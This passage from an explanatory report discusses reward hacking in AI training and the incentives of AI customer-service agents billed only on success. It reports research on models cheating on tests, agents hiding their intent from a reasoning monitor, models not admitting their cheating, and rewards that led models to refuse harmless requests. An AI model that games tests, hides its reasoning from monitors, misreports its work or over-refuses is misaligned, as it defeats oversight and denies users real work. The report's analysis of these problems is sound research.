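The experiments described so far tested models after training, when passing no longer brought a reward. A model might cheat on a hard task because training rewarded similar behaviour, because it learned from human writing that people cut corners under pressure, or because it misunderstood the instructions. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers have to train otherwise similar models with different rewards and compare them.

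Gui argues that models learned to search for existing fixes because their training environments accidentally contained the answers. This is plausible, and would explain why they searched even when there was nothing to find. But Gui compared different released models, not one model trained with and without leaked answers. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model of that name, warns that reinforcement learning can reinforce cheating and says that the model's developers noticed a tendency to cheat in early experiments.

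*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It trained GPT-OSS-20B on programming tasks that the model could pass by cheating, and measured how often the model cheated on ImpossibleBench before and after. It did the same with copies that had already been through character training, which tries to give a model good values or rules to follow. Character training did not prevent reward hacking, so it may not be enough when the reward favours cheating. But the experiment does not separate the effect of task difficulty from the effect of tests that are easy to fool.

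Højmark and colleagues came closer to testing a reward for honesty. Their late snapshot of o3 broke its promise far less often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but they changed the model's belief about the reward, not the reward itself.

Developers can also penalise cheating directly. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes training coding agents with a lower reward for attempts that match known patterns of cheating. It warns that removing known loopholes beforehand is not enough, because agents may find new ones as they improve. Penalties can teach a model to hide its cheating. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which the training reward depended partly on a monitor of the model's reasoning. Under strong training, agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

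### Credit for reporting failure

Another approach is to reward an agent for reporting that it can't complete a task. Suppose an honest report earns *t*, a cheat that the verifier catches loses *λ*, and an ordinary failure still earns 0. The expected reward for cheating is then

*h* − *λ*(1 − *h*).

Reporting has the higher expected reward if the verifier catches more than

(1 − *t*)/(1 + *λ*)

of the cheats. But the agent also earns more by giving up on any task where its chance of honest success is below *t*.

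| Credit for a report (*t*) | Penalty for a caught cheat (*λ*) | Share of cheats the verifier must catch | Chance of success below which giving up pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 45% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 23% | 10% |

A large credit discourages cheating even with a weak verifier, but it teaches the agent to abandon tasks it could often solve. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly found that models exploited uneven rewards by refusing harmless or ambiguous requests. A small credit combined with a penalty for cheating avoids much of this problem, provided the penalty doesn't just teach the agent to hide its cheating better.

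The verifier can't rely on the agent to report whether it cheated. When AISI asked models about their attempted cheating, the models didn't consistently acknowledge it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood what was allowed.

The abort option in ImpossibleBench shows that some trained models will honestly give up on a task if allowed to, but it changed the test, not the training reward. Mohamadi and colleagues did change the reward, scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer, and their models guessed less. However, they trained on puzzles and mathematics problems, where a model could guess but had no tests to tamper with. Neither result shows how much less agents would cheat if training gave them credit for failing honestly.

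Developers could test whether rewarding honest reports reduces cheating by training an agent on tasks they have deliberately made impossible. Any solution that passes must be a cheat, so training could give it 0 and give an honest report of the problem 1. If one of eight attempts reported the problem and the others cheated or failed, the report's reward would be 0.875 above the group's average, the same advantage that a lone successful cheat gets under the usual reward. The developers could mix in solvable tasks, where a report would earn nothing, to discourage the agent from giving up too easily. But the agent might learn only to recognise contradictory tests, and could still cheat on a task that is possible in principle but too hard for it.

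## AI services billed only on success

Some companies now charge for AI agents only when the agent succeeds, much as a contingent-fee lawyer is paid only for winning. Most of these agents handle customer service. A vendor sells the agent to a business, and the business's customers ask it for help. The vendor usually has to judge from the conversation alone whether a customer got that help, and the vendor's revenue depends on how it defines success.

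### What counts as success

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, launched its agent Fin in 2023 at $0.99 per resolved conversation. Under Intercom's terms, this charge applies when a customer confirms that the answer worked, or gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help. If Fin runs on another company's helpdesk software, 24 hours of silence counts as a resolution under Fin's terms. *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a case study by Intercom's payments provider, Stripe, instead says that the charge applies only when a customer confirms that the answer worked.

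In March 2026 Intercom started charging for "outcomes", which include some handovers to people. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) argues that a billing dispute may need a person's approval even after Fin has done most of the work, and that Intercom earned nothing for that work under the old pricing. Intercom now charges $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the buyer designed to end in a handover. It doesn't charge when Fin hands over a conversation because the customer asked for a person or seemed frustrated.

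Zendesk, a competitor, introduced narrower terms in May 2026. It charges nothing when a person has to finish the job, even if the agent first collected information or checked the customer's identity. If a customer stays silent for 72 hours after an answer, Zendesk uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the agent solved the problem, and charges only if the result is yes.

| | Intercom's Fin | Zendesk |
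|---|---|---|
| Customer has to confirm success | No | No |
| Silence after an answer | Charge | Charge if a language model approves |
| Handover that the buyer built into a procedure | Charge | No charge |
| Handover because the customer asked for a person | Usually no charge | No charge |
| Who decides what counts | Intercom, using fixed rules | Zendesk, using its own model |

If a buyer has set Fin to collect details before a handover, and a customer asks for a person but leaves without giving those details, Intercom still charges for a resolution.

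Buyers can check the count of resolutions afterwards. Intercom lets them find each conversation it charged for, and Zendesk also shows why it classified a conversation as it did. Neither company's terms mention an outside auditor. Zendesk (2026) says a separate AI model independently confirms each resolution, but Zendesk runs that model and earns money when the model confirms one.

Less is known about OpenAI's terms. In August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that some major customers could pay only for completed tasks, such as support conversations. The information came from one person with direct knowledge, and OpenAI declined to comment, according to 机器之心's Chinese summary, *OpenAI新付费方式* (2026). About a week later, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was testing charges based on results, according to 界面's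 *OpenAI拟拓展芯片设计等垂直行业，并下调部分模型价格* (2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a definition of a completed task.

### Which requests the vendor would prefer

Fin's price is the same for a question about a $5 delivery as for a $5,000 billing dispute, so it resembles an outcome reward of 1 more than a contingent fee. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, wants pricing closer to a lawyer's percentage. According to 机器之心, he gave the example of charging $2 for helping a client earn an extra $20 or $40. It is hard to show that the agent caused the increase, since sales also rise because of new products, advertising or the time of year.

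Unlike a model in training, a vendor pays for computation. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected profit at a price of $0.99 is

0.99*p* − *c*.

If a question about opening hours cost 10 cents to handle and Fin succeeded 90% of the time, Intercom would make about 79 cents per question on average. If a question about a technical fault cost 50 cents and Fin succeeded 40% of the time, Intercom would lose about 10 cents. The vendor would therefore prefer short, common questions. The buyer decides which conversations to send, but the vendor can design the agent to give up sooner on difficult ones or use less computation on them.

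Intercom's early pricing suggests that profit per conversation isn't the only consideration. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom expected each resolution to cost $1.21, so it was prepared to lose 22 cents on every success while the product was new. Intercom also says that Fin's average resolution rate rose every month, to 67%, while Fin took on harder questions. That would be evidence against cherry-picking, but Intercom doesn't break the rate down by difficulty.

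Fin's sales prices create a different incentive, which is to interpret the buyer's criteria generously. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin decides that a potential customer meets the criteria and $0.99 when it decides that they don't. The buyer writes the criteria, but Fin applies them. HubSpot, another software company, charges $1 for each sales lead its agent recommends. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* points out that this price doesn't depend on whether the lead buys anything.

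### When the conversation ends

Billing that counts a customer's silence as success can reward guessing. Intercom charges for a resolution if Fin answers a vague question wrongly and the customer leaves, but it charges nothing if Fin asks what the customer meant and the customer leaves.

Suppose 100 customers ask a vague question. If Fin answers immediately, 50 get the right answer. If it asks for details first, 20 never reply, but 64 of the other 80 get the right answer. In both cases, 40% of those who get a wrong answer leave without complaining. The last column adds a check that catches three quarters of these silent failures and approves every right answer.

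| Fin's first response | Problems solved | Charges if silence is enough | Charges with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 50 | 70 | 55 |
| Asks for details | 64 | 70 | 66 |

If a customer's silence is enough to count as success, asking for details solves 14 more problems but earns the vendor almost nothing extra. With the check, the vendor earns more by asking for details. Zendesk's model may have this effect, but how well it works depends on how many failures it catches, which Zendesk doesn't report in its terms.

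A model that reads only the conversation will also miss some failures. It may detect an irrelevant answer, but it can't detect that a customer followed the instructions at home and they didn't work. The Pricing Conundrum gives the example of a furniture shopper who gives up and buys from a competitor. This shopper's chat log may look just like a satisfied shopper's.

Intercom charges at most once per conversation. After a chargeable answer, more work adds cost but no revenue, so the company has a reason to stop early. For phone calls, it charges $1.99 if the caller gets at least one answer to a question and the call then disconnects for any reason.

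Intercom discourages stopping early by removing the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. But this rule contains nothing about customers who start a new conversation or phone the business instead.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

Pay-on-success pricing shifts one cost of failure, the computation used, from the buyer to the vendor. Under per-token pricing, the buyer pays for computation whether or not it achieves anything. A vendor paid only on success is like a lawyer working on contingency, who isn't paid for the hours spent on a lost case.

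The buyer and its customers still bear most of the harm from a wrong answer, because the vendor's loss doesn't grow with the harm. Suppose Intercom's agent, Fin, wrongly tells a customer that a $500 purchase isn't refundable. If the customer complains, Intercom doesn't earn its $0.99 fee and still pays for the computation. If the customer believes the answer and leaves, Intercom earns $0.99, the customer loses $500, and the business may lose future sales.

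Cognition, which sells a programming agent, accepts more of the risk. According to 机器之心, Cognition promises business customers up to $10 million in credits if the engineering work it delivers is worth less than they paid. Credits are less useful than cash to a customer that no longer wants the service, but the promise still makes Cognition's loss depend on how far the work falls short.

Reputation probably restrains these vendors more than it restrains lawyers, because a business can review thousands of Fin's conversations and switch to a competitor. The business would have to look for failures itself, though, because some customers leave without reporting them.

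### Evidence of overcharging

The vendors' terms make their incentives clear, but the effect of those incentives on behaviour has not been measured. There seem to be no public figures on how many silent customers still had a problem, how many contacted the business again another way, or how many charges buyers disputed.

Individual complaints show that the problem can happen. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, Intercom customer bosbeest (2025) described stepping in when Fin was completely wrong and a customer needed urgent help. Because the customer hadn't yet asked for a person, Fin counted its own answer as a resolution. Intercom's terms still allow that charge. In *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, a 2024 Zendesk discussion, a buyer reported that Zendesk had counted conversations as resolved when the user left with the problem clearly unresolved.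 Zendesk has since changed its terms. Neither post shows how common such errors are, and people with correct bills have little reason to post.

Vendors' resolution rates don't settle the question either. Intercom's 67% combines confirmed and assumed resolutions. According to *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), Zendesk's reported rate now includes conversations that failed the language-model check, although Zendesk doesn't charge for them. If 45 of 100 conversations passed the check and 15 failed it, the reported rate would rise from 45% to 60% without any change in the agent.

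Fin doesn't receive the $0.99, so the price can affect its behavior only through how Intercom builds, trains or instructs it. Intercom's head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, told Stripe that the whole company now focuses on raising resolution rates, which is evidence that the price influences its staff. They could raise the rate by improving Fin's answers or by making it harder to reach a person. By default, Fin hands frustrated customers to a person without charge, which goes against Intercom's short-term revenue.

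Intercom's pricing change in March 2026 could provide a better test, because a planned handover earned the company nothing before the change and as much as a resolution afterwards. If planned handovers became more common for the same kinds of request, and buyers hadn't changed their procedures, the new price would be a likely cause. A survey of randomly chosen customers who had stopped replying would show how often buyers were charged for a real solution in those cases.

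### Paying for a closer look

A buyer could also check the work itself, but checking every result may cost more than it saves. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contract in which the buyer starts with a cheap check and pays for a more expensive evaluation only in some cases. It focuses mainly on vendors that secretly use a cheaper model than the buyer expects.

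The buyer first commits to a set of payments and a rule for when to look more closely. The vendor then chooses a model, which the buyer can't see, and delivers the work. The buyer runs the cheap check and, depending on the result, either pays immediately or orders the expensive evaluation and pays according to the evaluation's result. A payment can be zero but never negative, so the vendor can't owe money for bad work.

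The researchers tested the idea with data from AlpacaEval, a collection of 805 prompts with ratings of models' answers. The vendor could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three. The cheap check tested whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the expensive one compared it with an answer from GPT-4. An answer that won the comparison was worth $2 to the buyer.

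The best contract applied the second check, a comparison, only to short answers. GPT-4o mini tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o, so length was some evidence of which model the vendor had used. The contract paid $0.47 for a short answer that won the comparison, nothing for one that lost, and $0.03 for any long answer. This made GPT-4o the vendor's most profitable choice and left the buyer with an average gain of $1.00, 14% more than under the best contract without a selective second check.

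A second experiment used 500 software bugs from SWE-bench and six OpenAI models. The buyer ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. When extra tests were cheap, the best contract had the buyer order them if the first two both passed. When they were more expensive, the buyer ordered them only if both failed, and above a certain price ordered none. Ordering extra tests only after two failures saves money because a good model rarely fails twice. If it passes 65% of tests, it passes both of the first two 42% of the time and fails both only 12% of the time. When the researchers varied the number of tests, the best combination was three at first and 17 more if needed.

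Both results are calculations from benchmark data, and no vendor signed one of these contracts or changed models because of it. The calculations assume that the buyer knows how often each model would pass each check. They also assume that the vendor responds to money, which is more plausible here than in experiments that promise money to a model, because the vendor is a company choosing which model to run.

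The cost of evaluating work can also use up the whole benefit of a contract. In one of the paper's examples, good work is worth $2 to the buyer and costs the vendor $1, but the buyer can recognise it only by paying $1 for an evaluation. After paying for the work and the evaluation, the buyer gains nothing.

The buyer could spend less on checking by evaluating only a random sample of jobs. It could check one job in ten and pay $10 if that job is done well, which gives the vendor the same average payment and cuts the average cost of checking to 10 cents. With one check in a thousand and a payment of $1,000, checking would cost almost nothing. Few vendors would accept pay that depends so heavily on chance, so Saig and colleagues also study contracts in which a check can only lower the payment. Under that rule, random checks can still save the buyer money, but only up to a limit.

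Zendesk's terms already use a similar two-stage check. The customer's silence is an easily observed first sign of success, and a language model then examines the conversation more closely. The main difference is that the seller runs both checks. A buyer could add its own by phoning a few of the customers who went silent, starting with the cases where a mistake would be most expensive.
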